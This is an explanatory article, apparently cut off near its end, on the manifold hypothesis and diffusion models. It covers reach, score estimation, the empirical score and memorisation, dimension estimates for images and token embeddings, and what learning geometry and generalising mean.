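# Do generative models learn the shape of their data, and does that make them generalise?

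## Background: data near a surface, and how a diffusion model samples

A generative model is a computer program that learns from examples, such as photographs, recordings or molecular structures, and then produces new ones of the same kind. In statistical terms, the examples come from an unknown probability distribution, and the model has to draw new samples from it after seeing only a finite set. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Standard methods for estimating an arbitrary distribution need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension, so the task seems infeasible for images at first.

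The usual reply is that images are far from arbitrary. According to the *manifold hypothesis*, real data lie on or near a smooth surface, a manifold, whose dimension is much lower than that of the space around it. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, give the intuition in two parts. Set every pixel at random and, for all practical purposes, a natural image will never come up, so natural images fill almost none of the space. Yet anyone can deform a natural image slightly and get another natural image, so the set is smooth as well as thin. (Published estimates put the dimension of image datasets orders of magnitude below the number of pixel values.)

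Diffusion models, the main subject here, produce convincing images that are not in their training sets. *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues, 2025) describes a leading conjecture that they do this by adapting to the surface near which the data lie. To judge the conjecture, we need precise terms for describing the surface and a precise account of how the models sample. The unit circle in the plane is enough to introduce both.

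### The geometry, on a circle

The unit circle consists of all points (a, b) with a² + b² = 1. Each point has two coordinates, so the *ambient dimension* D is 2. A point that stays on the circle can only move forwards or backwards along it, so the *intrinsic dimension* k is 1.

At the point (1, 0), the *tangent* direction runs up and down, along the circle, and the *normal* direction runs left and right, perpendicular to it. A step of 0.1 in the tangent direction ends at (1, 0.1), about 0.005 from the circle. The same step in the normal direction ends 0.1 from the circle, about twenty times as far. A manifold has k tangent directions at each point and D − k normal ones. The circle has one of each, but normal directions can far outnumber tangent ones. If 32 by 32 colour images lay on a surface with k = 30, each image would have 30 tangent directions and 3,042 normal ones.

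*Nearest-point projection* sends a point off the manifold to the closest point on it. For the unit circle, this means dividing the point by its length, so (1.2, 0) goes to (1, 0). This fails only at the centre, which is equally far from every point of the circle. Herbert Federer introduced a measure of regularity called the *reach*, which is the largest distance from the manifold within which every point has exactly one nearest point on it. A circle or sphere of radius r has reach r, so the unit circle has reach 1.

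Aamari, Kim and colleagues (2017) proved in *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* that either a tight bend or a bottleneck can set the reach. A curve that somewhere bends as tightly as a circle of radius 0.1 has a reach of at most 0.1. A bottleneck is a place where two stretches of the manifold nearly touch. If they pass 0.1 apart, the reach is at most 0.05, however straight they are, because a point midway between them has a nearest point on both. On the unit circle, both features give a reach of 1, because the radius of curvature is 1 everywhere and opposite points are 2 apart, with the centre halfway between them.

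Federer also showed how to compute the reach from the manifold's points and tangents. For each pair of points p and q, he divides the squared distance between them by twice the distance from q to the tangent line at p (the tangent plane, in higher dimensions). The reach is the smallest such ratio. On the unit circle, every pair gives a ratio of 1.

### Support, and why a curve has no ordinary density

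The *support* of a distribution is the smallest closed set that has probability 1. If probability is spread evenly around the unit circle, the support is the circle. If some of it is then shifted so that the upper half has three quarters of the probability, the support stays the same, because it depends on where the data can lie and not on how often each part occurs.

A distribution of this kind has no density in the ordinary sense. A density in the plane gives the probability of a region as an integral over the region's area. The circle has no area, so any density integrates to 0 over it, but the distribution puts probability 1 there. If the circle is thickened into a ring that extends a distance h to either side, the ring has area 4πh, and probability spread evenly over it has density 1/(4πh). That is about 8 when h is 0.01 and about 80 when h is 0.001, and it grows without limit as the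 ring thins. One can still define a density *along* the circle, equal to 1/(2π), but it is measured per unit of length rather than area.

This matters because diffusion models work with the *score*, the gradient of the log-density. At each point of the ambient space, the score is an arrow pointing in the direction in which the log-density rises fastest. If the data have no density in the plane, the score is undefined there. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, encountered this problem when they trained a network to estimate the score of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs. The training loss fell for a while and then fluctuated irregularly. When they added almost invisible Gaussian noise, with variance 0.0001 on pixel values from 0 to 1, the loss converged. Gaussian noise can move a data point anywhere,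 so the noised data have a density whose support is the whole ambient space.

### A diffusion model, step by step

A diffusion model uses the same remedy at every strength, from negligible noise to noise that drowns the data. The simplest version, which Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, also uses, takes a data point x₀ and adds independent Gaussian noise of variance t to each coordinate:

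xₜ = x₀ + √t · z, with z a standard Gaussian vector.

At t = 0.01 the circle turns into a fuzzy ring. At t = 100 the typical displacement is 10 in each coordinate, and the result is hard to distinguish from a Gaussian blob. For images, *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) uses standard deviations √t from 0.002 to 80. Other versions shrink the data while the noise grows, so that the total variance stays fixed. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) brought both kinds into one framework.

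Next comes training. A neural network m receives a noisy point and its noise level, and has to output the clean point. The loss is the squared error

‖m(xₜ, t) − x₀‖²,

averaged over data points, draws of noise and noise levels. Many different clean points could have led to the same noisy one, and the output with the smallest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each of them is. This is the expected clean point, E[x₀ | xₜ = x]. It need not look like data. Under heavy noise on the circle it sits near the centre, and for CIFAR-10 Karras and colleagues show the ideal output fading into the average of the whole dataset as the noise grows.

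The denoiser gives the score through a short calculation. Write pₜ for the density of the noised data. At a point x, pₜ(x) is an average of Gaussian bumps of variance t, one centred at each possible clean point y. The gradient of a single bump at x is the bump's height times (y − x)/t. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient divided by the value, so the score is the average of (y − x)/t, weighted by how probable it is that y produced x. In other words:

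score(x, t) = (E[x₀ | xₜ = x] − x) / t.

Suppose the data lie evenly around the circle, t is 0.01 and the noisy point is (1.2, 0). The expected clean point is about (0.996, 0), slightly inside the circle because it is an average over a short arc. The score is then (0.996 − 1.2)/0.01, or about −20.4 in the horizontal direction, which is a strong pull back towards the circle.

Statisticians know this identity as Tweedie's formula. They can use it to compute the expected clean value from an estimate of the density of the noisy observations, without knowing how the clean values are distributed. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* covers its use on inflated effect sizes in genetics. Diffusion models instead use the formula to compute the score from the denoiser's output. One can also train the network to output the score directly, with (x₀ − xₜ)/t as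 its target. Song and Ermon used this method, called *denoising score matching*. The error in the score is the denoising error divided by t, so at any one noise level the two kinds of training have the same optimum.

What remains is to run the noising backwards. Start from a draw of pure Gaussian noise with a large variance and lower t in small steps of size Δt. There are two standard ways to take a step. The first is a discrete version of the *reverse-time stochastic equation*:

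x ← x + Δt · score(x, t) + √Δt · (fresh Gaussian noise).

The second belongs to the *probability-flow equation*, which has no randomness after the starting point:

x ← x + ½ Δt · score(x, t).

With the formula for the score substituted into these updates, the stochastic sampler moves the point a fraction Δt/t of the way to the expected clean point and then adds fresh noise. The deterministic sampler moves it half as far and adds no noise. The fresh noise spreads the points out, and the extra distance the stochastic sampler moves them exactly offsets this spreading. With an exact score and vanishingly small steps, the two samplers therefore give the same distribution at every noise level, though their individual paths differ.

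With real networks and finite steps, the stochastic sampler and the probability flow can give different results. Song and colleagues compared samplers on CIFAR-10 by Fréchet inception distance, which measures the distance between the feature statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). For the version of noising described here, a stochastic sampler with 1,000 steps scored 4.79 and the probability flow scored 15.41. With a corrective step after each ordinary one, the scores were 3.60 and 3.51, so most of the gap was accumulated error. Karras and colleagues later reached 1.97 on the same dataset with only 35 evaluations of the network per image.

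### Other families of generative model

*Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) describes diffusion models and the closely related flow models as the main way to learn and sample from high-dimensional distributions. *Flow matching*, the nearest relative of diffusion, pairs points of noise with data points, draws a path between them (often a straight line), and trains a network to predict the velocity along such paths. Sampling then follows the predicted velocity from noise to data.

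*Normalising flows*, an older kind of model, learn an invertible map from Gaussian noise to data, built so that the density of any output is easy to compute. They are trained by maximum likelihood, which means raising the density at the training examples. A *variational autoencoder* pairs an encoder, which compresses each example into a short code, with a decoder that turns codes back into examples. Its training maximises a lower bound on the likelihood. *Generative adversarial networks* are trained without a likelihood. A generator turns noise into samples, a second network learns to tell those samples from real data, and the generator learns to produce samples that the second network mistakes for real data.

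### The best possible score copies the training set

The expected clean point in the formula above is an average over the true distribution, which nobody has. Training can only average the loss over n training points y₁, …, yₙ, so the output that minimises the loss is an average over those points alone. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, write it out:

m(x, t) = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖² / 2t) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − yⱼ‖² / 2t).

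The corresponding score, called the *empirical score*, is the exact score of the noised training set. It is the only minimiser of the training loss, and one can compute it from the data without training a model.

Chen works through the smallest case, two training points on a line at −1 and 1. The weighted average simplifies to tanh(x/t). For a noisy point at x = 0.2, it equals 0.20 when t is 1, 0.96 when t is 0.1, and 1 to many decimal places when t is 0.01. As the noise falls, the average moves towards the nearer training point.

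We can compare the empirical score with the true one on the circle. Suppose the true distribution is even around the circle and the training set is the four points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Consider a noisy point on the circle at 30 degrees, with t = 0.01. The true score there has size 0.5 and points inwards, with no component along the circle because the distribution is even. The empirical score has size 52. Nearly all its weight is on (1, 0), so it has a component of 50 along the circle towards that point and a component of 13 inwards. The empirical score, which minimises the loss, therefore moves the noisy point to a training example even though it was already on the circle.

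A sampler that follows the empirical score down to t = 0 exactly reverses the noise that training added to the training set, so it ends on one of the n training points, each with probability 1/n. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) compares this to nearest-neighbour retrieval. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) makes the same point for any finite training set, but adds that trained networks do not behave this way. Dodson and colleagues measured both behaviours, counting a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. By that test, a network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images produced copies in 92.2% of samples, and one trained on 50,000 images produced none.

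Anything new in a diffusion model's output must therefore come from the network's departures from the function that minimises its training loss. These departures can as easily be wrong as right, and the training points alone do not determine which are right. The four compass points lie on the unit circle, but they also lie on every ellipse a² + c·ab + b² = 1 with c between −2 and 2. *Density estimation on an unknown submanifold* (2019) notes that infinitely many submanifolds pass through any finite set of points. A lower limit on the reach rules out the most extreme ones. Here a limit of 0.5 excludes the ellipse with c = 1, whose reach is 0.47, but still allows every value of c from 0 to 0.9. The puzzle is why a trained network's errors should move its samples along the true surface rather than off it or along one of the others.

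## Whether real data lie near a low-dimensional manifold

Asking why a network's errors should move samples along the true surface assumes that such a surface exists. Data on the unit circle have one by construction, but the claim that photographs also lie near one is empirical. That claim has several versions, and each would be refuted by different findings.

### Versions of the hypothesis

In the *exact* version, all the probability lies on one smooth manifold of dimension k, with k smaller than D. Many theorems assume this, but data alone can hardly test it, because some manifold passes through any finite set of points. A sample can count against it only if we also limit the manifold's size and how sharply it can bend. Taken literally, it is false for photographs. Camera sensors add random error to every pixel, which spreads the data in all D directions. Rounding each pixel to one of 256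 levels then leaves a finite set of points, whose dimension is 0. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues defend the assumption as a first step that is useful even if it is slightly off.

The *near-manifold* version requires only that the average distance from the data to such a manifold be small. It is false if every manifold of the permitted size and reach is far from a substantial part of the data.

Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, argued that image data lie on a *union of manifolds*, meaning separate pieces whose dimensions can differ. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, an 8 can presumably vary in more ways than a 1. A single manifold can also have separate pieces, as two separate circles do, but its dimension must be the same everywhere. Finding two regions of different dimension would therefore refute the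 single-manifold hypothesis but not the union hypothesis. The union hypothesis fails if the pieces cross or join, and it is no longer a claim about low dimension if some of them have as many dimensions as the ambient space.

The weakest version of the claim is that the data look low-dimensional *at some scale*. For example, a unit circle thickened into a ring that extends 0.01 to either side looks two-dimensional at a resolution of 0.001, like a one-dimensional curve at 0.1, and like a point at 10. Apparent dimension can also rise with scale, as when a tightly wound spiral looks like a curve from close up and a disc from further away. Refuting this version would require finding a dimension near D at every scale that matters. For a diffusion model, those scales have a lower limit because sampling stops at a small positive noise level. In the sampler of Karras and colleagues, that level is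 a standard deviation of 0.002, which is smaller than one step between pixel levels.

### A formal test

Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, devised a test for the near-manifold version. The user scales the data to fit in a ball of radius 1 and chooses a dimension k, a largest volume V (for a curve, its length), a smallest reach τ and a tolerated mean squared distance ε. From a random sample the algorithm returns one of two verdicts:

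- some k-dimensional manifold with volume at most CV and reach at least τ/C has a mean squared distance of at most Cε from the data;
- no k-dimensional manifold with volume at most V/C and reach at least Cτ has a mean squared distance of ε/C or less.

Here C is a constant that depends only on k. Because of this slack, both verdicts can be true of a borderline distribution, and either is then a correct answer. The algorithm answers correctly with probability at least 1 − δ if the sample size is of the order of

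n = [N ln⁴(N/ε) + ln(1/δ)] / ε², with N = V · [1/τᵏ + 1/(ετ)^(k/2)].

The number of images required, N, does not depend on the ambient dimension D, so a million extra pixels would not raise it. But the intrinsic dimension is in the exponent. With V = 1, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, N is about 42 for a curve and about 10⁴⁵ for a manifold of dimension 30. The bound on the number of arithmetic operations is in turn exponential in n. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, also object that Fefferman and colleagues do not give the values of key constants, so nobody can run the test as it stands. The evidence on images therefore comes from estimates of dimension, which are easier to compute but harder to interpret.

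### Dimension from the distances between neighbours

On a k-dimensional surface with locally even density, the number of data points within a small distance r of a given point grows like rᵏ. If doubling the radius doubles the count, the data are locally a curve; if it quadruples the count, they are a surface. Levina and Bickel turned this into a maximum-likelihood estimate. Let Tⱼ be the distance from a point to its j-th nearest neighbour, and use m neighbours in all:

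estimated k = 1 / [average of log(Tₘ/Tⱼ) over j = 1, …, m − 1].

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021), Pope, Zhu and colleagues averaged the bracketed quantity over the points in each of seven image collections, with m between 3 and 20. Their dimension estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, 22 to 37 for MS-COCO (everyday scenes) and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 pixel values each. These are the best-known figures in favour of the manifold hypothesis.

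Neighbours carry little information when the dimension k is large. The nearest of 20 neighbours lies at about 5% of the distance to the twentieth if k is 1, but at about 90% if k is 30, so the neighbours are then all nearly equally far away. Halving their distance when k is 30 would take 2³⁰ (about a billion) times as many images. With any realistic dataset, the ball that contains the neighbours therefore covers much of the manifold. Because the manifold bends or ends inside that ball, the number of neighbours within distance r grows more slowly than rᵏ, and the estimate of k comes out too low.

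Pope and colleagues checked their method on images of known dimension. They generated pictures of basenji dogs using a generative adversarial network with 128 inputs, all but 10 of them fixed. The estimates settled around 10, as they should. But an estimator can be accurate at 10 and badly wrong at 100, as the comparison further down shows, so this check does little to support a figure of 43. Researchers who use neighbour distances today tend to allow for this problem. *3L-D* (2026), which introduces a collection of low-light photographs, relies on how the estimates change with illumination rather than on their absolute values, because the estimators underestimate high dimensions and are sensitive to noise.

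### Dimension from a trained denoiser

A diffusion model offers another way to measure dimension. In the circle example of the previous section, the score just outside the circle was large in the normal direction and zero in the tangent direction. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) used this difference to estimate dimension in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*. They make 4D copies of a data point, add a little noise to each, and compute the network's score at each noisy copy. Near a manifold, these score vectors nearly all lie in the D − k normal directions. A singular value decomposition finds the independent directions in a collection of vectors and how far the collection extends in each. Here it gives D − k large values and k small ones, so the estimate of k is the number of small values.

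They compared this with the neighbour method on spheres and on two kinds of synthetic image, one showing squares and one showing blurred blobs, where the dimension was known:

| Data | True dimension | Neighbour distances (m = 5) | Score vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 10 | 9.6 | 11 |
| Sphere | 50 | 35.5 | 51 |
| Images of blobs | 20 | 16.3 | 21 |
| Images of blobs | 100 | 39.7 | 98 |
| Images of squares | 100 | 37.7 | 100 |
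| MNIST | unknown | 14.1 | 152 |

For MNIST, the two methods give estimates that differ by a factor of ten. Stanczuk and colleagues checked them using autoencoders, networks that compress each image into a given number of values and then restore it. The restoration error was still falling steeply at 14 values and levelled off around 152. This evidence is indirect, because an autoencoder can need more values than the manifold has dimensions. In principle, though, 2k + 1 values are enough for any k-dimensional manifold. If k were 14, that would be 29 values, far fewer than 152. A true dimension of 14 therefore looks unlikely, and the published figures for larger photographs are probably too low as well.

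Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues (2025), in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension*, found that the training loss measures the manifold's dimension, k. Suppose the network has to remove noise of variance t from a point on the manifold. It can remove nearly all the noise in the normal directions, because that noise moves the point off the manifold. Noise in a tangent direction moves the point to another plausible position on the manifold, so the network cannot distinguish it from variation in the data, and a squared error of about t remains for each of the k tangent directions. The total squared error divided by t is therefore about k, provided the noise is small compared with both the manifold's radius of curvature and the distance over which the data density changes.

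Real data also scatter around the manifold. If they have a Gaussian spread of variance s² in every normal direction, Yeats and colleagues prove that

average loss / t ≥ k + (D − k) · s²/(t + s²).

The extra term can be large because D − k is large. For 32 by 32 colour images with k = 30, D − k is 3,042. If the images' spread around the manifold is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the extra term is 3,042 × 0.0099, or about 30, which doubles the measured dimension. If the spread equals the noise's standard deviation, the measured dimension is about 1,550. The dimension measured from a denoiser therefore depends on the noise level, just as the ring had one dimension or two depending on the resolution.

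The formula is a lower bound, which a perfect denoiser attains when the data have no thickness. An imperfect denoiser leaves more error and so overstates the dimension, by an amount that depends on the network. On a 32-dimensional torus in 128 dimensions, Yeats and colleagues found average errors between 4 and 17 with a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and about 29 with a simpler fully connected network. Estimates from neighbour distances were more accurate there, with errors of about 3. But on a 128-dimensional surface in 256 dimensions, they were off by 79 or more, while estimates from the transformer's loss were off by 0.5 to 4.5. *FiGuRO* (2026) reports the same sensitivity to the network, with estimates that stayed artificially high at small noise levels. Too little training data can instead make the estimate too low, because a network that has begun to memorise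 has lost some of the true directions, as *Losing dimensions* (2024) describes.

### One manifold or several

Brown and colleagues tested two parts of the union hypothesis separately, namely that the pieces are disconnected and that their dimensions differ.

Brown and colleagues tested whether image data form disconnected pieces by using a limitation of models that turn noise into images with a single continuous function, such as variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks. A continuous function cannot split a connected region of noise into separate pieces, so it must map some noise into the gaps between them, which is one source of bad samples. If digits or object classes are separate pieces, then a set of small models, one per class, should beat one large model. They compared the two using Wasserstein autoencoders, which are related to variational autoencoders, with equal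 computing budgets. On MNIST the Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better, fell from 19.1 for the single model to 13.5 for the class models, and on CIFAR-10 it fell from 146.7 to 133.3. Splitting the data at random instead of by class made both scores worse, so the additional parameters do not explain the gain.

The results on the other datasets support the hypothesis less well. On SVHN, photographs of house numbers, the random split scored 77.6 and the class split 83.7, though scores varied widely between runs. On CIFAR-100 the class models did far worse than the single model, which Brown and colleagues attribute to too few images per class. Even where splitting by class helped, the reason may be that a single class is easier to model, whether or not a gap separates it from the others.

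The evidence that dimension varies within a dataset is firmer. Brown and colleagues applied the neighbour formula to each class separately and found a wide range of estimates in every dataset except SVHN. The formula tends to underestimate dimension, but that bias alone would not create large differences between classes of equal size. The score method, which has different biases, also gives different estimates for different classes. Stanczuk and colleagues used it to obtain 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. A single manifold of fixed dimension is therefore a poor description even of handwritten digits.

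### Photographs with full-dimensional neighbourhoods

All the estimates so far give one number per dataset or per class. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) measured dimension around individual photographs and at many noise levels in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*. Their results are the most serious challenge to the idea that real data lie near a low-dimensional manifold.

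They began by learning the density itself. An ordinary diffusion network outputs the score, from which one can recover the log-density only by adding up changes along a path. If two groups of images have no data between them, the score along the path is unreliable, and so is the difference in height between the groups. Guth and colleagues instead trained a network to output a single number U(x, t), an estimate of −log pₜ(x) for a noisy image x with noise variance t. Two conditions determine it. Its gradient with respect to the image has to match (x − x₀)/t, where x₀ is the clean image, which is the usual denoising task. Its derivative with respect to the noise variance has to match

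D/(2t) − ‖x − x₀‖²/(2t²).

The condition on the noise derivative links the noise levels. Groups of data that are far apart at low noise merge at high noise, so the network can learn their relative densities by tracking how density changes from low noise to high and back. At the highest level, t = 1,000, the noised data are almost Gaussian, and their known density fixes the remaining constant.

To check stability, Guth and colleagues trained two such networks on separate halves of ImageNet64, a set of photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. When each network trained on only 10 or 100 images, the two gave the same picture very different probabilities. When each trained on 100,000, they gave nearly the same probability for every picture. This agreement shows that the values do not depend on which photographs were in the training set, but, as Guth and colleagues say, it does not exclude an error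 that both networks share.

They then examined 50,000 greyscale test images, with D = 4,096. The most probable image had a density about 10^14,000 times that of the least probable. Images of small objects on blank backgrounds had the highest densities, and dense textures had the lowest. Low-density images still appear in a finite dataset, so they must occupy a vastly larger volume, and local dimension shows where that volume is.

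For a clean image x₀, Guth and colleagues define the effective dimension at noise variance t as the ideal denoiser's average squared error on noisy copies of x₀, divided by t. Yeats and colleagues derived the same quantity from the loss. Guth and colleagues prove that one can also calculate it from how fast the log-density at the image falls as the noise grows. The ring in the previous section illustrates this. Its density changed in inverse proportion to its width, and the exponent, −1, is k − D for a curve (k = 1) in the plane (D = 2).

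At large noise, every image had an effective dimension near 0. At variances between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻², the effective dimensions of different images at the same noise level covered almost the whole range from 0 to 4,096. Textured, low-density images had effective dimensions near 4,096 even at fairly large noise, so changing one slightly in almost any direction gives another image that is about as probable. Sparse, high-density images had effective dimensions far below 4,096 even when the noise was smaller than the step between adjacent pixel levels (a variance of about 10⁻⁵).

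The low dimensions measured below the pixel step are weaker evidence than the high dimensions above it, for two reasons. Pixel values are rounded, so the data hold no information about finer steps, and Guth and colleagues suspect that rounding caused a temporary dip in dimension there. The network was also not trained on variances below 10⁻⁹, so its output below that level reflects only how it extrapolates. Its density is smooth everywhere by design, which forces its effective dimension to 4,096 at small enough variances.

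By the formula of Yeats and colleagues, an image looks nearly full-dimensional only if its spread in most directions normal to the surface exceeds the noise. At a noise variance of 10⁻², that means a spread of more than 0.1 on the scale from black to white, or about 25 grey levels. An image that looks full-dimensional at that noise level therefore does not lie near a thin surface in any useful sense, even if the additional dimensions are treated as thickness. Network error pushes estimates upward, so it could account for some of the excess, but it would have to do so for textures and not for sparse images.

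The neighbour estimates of 26 to 43 dimensions for ImageNet contradict these findings less directly than they seem to, because the two methods measure dimension at different scales. A photograph's nearest neighbour is a different photograph, much farther away than the noise levels at which Guth and colleagues found thousands of dimensions, and effective dimension falls as the scale grows. The neighbour method is also biased downward, and together these differences allow the same collection to yield 40 dimensions by one method and thousands by the other.

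The learned density also gives evidence about whether image classes are disconnected. Lowering a photograph's contrast raises its learned density, so one can fade any photograph to plain grey and then fade in any other without crossing a low-density region. This suggests that the photographs in ImageNet64 form one connected set. The argument is weaker for MNIST, because that dataset doesn't contain faded digits.

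### Local dependence between pixels

Guth and colleagues conclude that the dimensions they measured are still too high to explain how networks learn image densities from so few examples, and that images must have some further regularity. One candidate, proposed by Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam (2024) in *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation*, is that distant parts of an image are nearly independent once the region between them is known. This property does not depend on the data having low dimension. A *Markov random field* expresses it mathematically as a graph whose nodes are the pixels. If every path between two groups of pixels passes through a third group, the first two are independent given the third.

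This differs in kind from a manifold assumption, because an image made of many independent parts varies in many dimensions, however simple each part is. If two pixels vary independently, each over an interval, their possible values fill a rectangle rather than a curve. If a picture of gravel consists of 64 patches that vary independently, each in 10 ways, the picture has 640 dimensions. Guth and colleagues found the highest values for textures.

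Learning can still be easier than the number of pixels suggests. Let r be the size of the largest group of pixels in which every pair is linked. Vandermeulen and colleagues prove that, with n examples, the best achievable error in estimating the density shrinks like n^(−1/(2+r)), compared with n^(−1/(2+D)) without the assumption. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 therefore requires 10^(2+r) examples, which is a million if the largest linked group is a block of 2 by 2 pixels. But they consider such short links too crude for photographs and suggest linking pixels up to about six steps apart. If diagonal steps count, the largest linked group is then a block of 7 by 7, and the formula gives 10⁵¹ examples. That is far fewer than for all the pixels together, but still far more than any dataset contains.

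Vandermeulen and colleagues offer modest evidence from images. In 100 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 pictures, adjacent pixels had similar values, and pixels far apart were much less related. Among pictures in which one particular pixel was near its median, two pixels a few columns apart looked almost independent. These comparisons involve pairs of pixels, whereas the assumption concerns whole regions. They propose adding the assumption to the manifold hypothesis, so that it describes long-range structure while the manifold describes local structure. The two are compatible at the level of patches, since an earlier study, which Fefferman and colleagues cite, found that 3 by 3 patches of images lie close to a two-dimensional surface called a Klein bottle.

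### Token embeddings

Robinson and colleagues studied *tokens*, the words or fragments of words into which a language model splits text. The model represents each token by a learned list of numbers called its embedding. For each token, they counted how many other embeddings lie within distance r of its own and plotted the logarithm of this count against that of r. On a manifold, the plot is a straight line with slope k while r is below the reach. A statistically significant change in slope is evidence against a manifold at that token.

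They also tested a weaker structure, a *fibre bundle*, which allows the slope to fall as r grows. The thickened ring's slope, for example, falls from 2 inside its width to 1 beyond it. A rising slope violates both structures. The slope rises, for example, at a point on a thread attached to a ball, where the data look like a curve until the radius reaches the ball.

Statistical tests at a significance level of 0.001, corrected for the number of tests, rejected the manifold hypothesis at 68 of 50,257 tokens in GPT-2, 33 of 32,016 in Llemma-7B, 40 of 32,016 in Mistral-7B and 54 of 50,254 in Pythia-6.9B. They rejected the fibre bundle hypothesis less often, at 19 tokens in GPT-2 and none in Pythia-6.9B. Some of the tokens with rejections have two meanings or grammatical roles, such as "affect" and "monitor".

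The test rejected the manifold hypothesis for only about one token in a thousand. A single rejection is enough to refute an exact manifold with the assumed reach, but these few are little evidence about whether most tokens lie near one. Nor is a token that passes evidence for a manifold. Robinson and colleagues chose the reach by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens, and if the true reach is smaller, a rejection can mean sharp curvature rather than a break in the surface. The spread of local dimensions is more informative. In GPT-2, at small radii, a quarter of the tokens had an estimated dimension of 20 or less and a quarter had 531 or more, so tokens, like image classes, do not share one dimension. But embeddings are a finite table that the model learned, not outside data it has to imitate. The result therefore shows that the manifold assumption can fail in practice, but it is not direct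 evidence about images.

### Theorems about exact manifolds and data of varying dimension

Most of the theory of diffusion models on low-dimensional data assumes that the data lie on one manifold with a single dimension k and a positive reach. If real data violate these assumptions, how much of the theory still applies depends on whether a result concerns the neighbourhood of one point or the whole distribution.

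Local results largely still hold when the data lie on several manifolds of different dimensions. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that, even in this case, the rate at which the noised log-density changes with the noise gives the local dimension. At a point on one manifold, the contributions of the others vanish as the noise shrinks, because a Gaussian centred a fixed distance away shrinks faster than any power of its width. The noise must be small compared with the distance to the next manifold, which for real data may be smaller than the step between pixel values or the noise already in the data.

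The standard assumptions fail where pieces meet. Two lines that cross have reach 0, because points on the bisector are equally far from both lines however close they are to the crossing. Any bound that divides by the reach, such as Fefferman and colleagues' sample size, is then infinite. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) studies such *stratified* spaces, which are made of smooth pieces of different dimensions. It proves that diffusion models and models trained by likelihood adapt to them, with error rates that depend on the dimension and smoothness of the pieces. It also shows that near regular points, which lie away from the joins, the score at small noise is nearly normal to a single piece.

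*Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) avoids assuming a manifold by replacing k with the Wasserstein dimension. This number determines how fast a random sample comes to resemble the distribution it was drawn from as the sample grows. Resemblance is measured by the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The Wasserstein dimension exists even for distributions that do not lie on a smooth surface, provided that extreme values are rare enough.

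None of these extensions reduces the dimension of the data. If a textured photograph has nearly 4,096 free directions at the noise levels that matter, it has almost no normal directions, and a bound based on its local dimension is hardly better than one based on the number of pixels. The manifold theorems approximately describe sparse images and digits, but they can apply to textures only at coarse scales, where fine detail counts as the manifold's thickness.

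## What it means to learn the geometry, and what it means to generalise

When data lie near a manifold, saying that a model has learned the geometry can mean several things, and so can saying that it generalises. Evidence for one of these meanings is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

### From the support to the density

In the weakest sense, a model has learned the geometry if it places its samples near the true support. The test is the distance from each generated sample to the nearest point of the manifold. A model with leakage fails this test because it puts probability at a non-negligible distance from the support, but a model can pass by outputting the same training image every time.

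Covering the whole support is harder. It depends on the distance from each point of the manifold to the nearest point the model can produce, instead of from the model's points to the manifold. The *Hausdorff distance* between the model's support and the true one is the larger of the worst-case distances in these two directions, and it is zero only if the supports coincide.

A small Hausdorff distance does not guarantee the right dimension or tangent directions. Ten thousand evenly spaced points come within 0.0004 of every point on the unit circle, but their dimension is 0. A sawtooth curve whose teeth rise at 45 degrees can stay within 0.001 of the circle and have the right dimension, but its tangents are wrong almost everywhere. Statisticians therefore compare tangent spaces separately, using the sine of the largest angle between them, which is 0.71 for the sawtooth.

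The last achievement is learning the correct density along the manifold, meaning how often data fall in each part of it. A model can manage the others without this one. Shen, Hsieh and He (2026), in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*, study models whose score is only roughly right at low noise. They point out that two very different distributions with the same support can both satisfy this condition, so it cannot guarantee the correct density.

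### Senses of generalisation

*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) uses "generalisation" to mean having both *novelty*, the absence of copying, and *fidelity*, closeness to the true distribution. A model that outputs pure noise is perfectly novel and one that copies its training set is faithful, so neither property is enough on its own.

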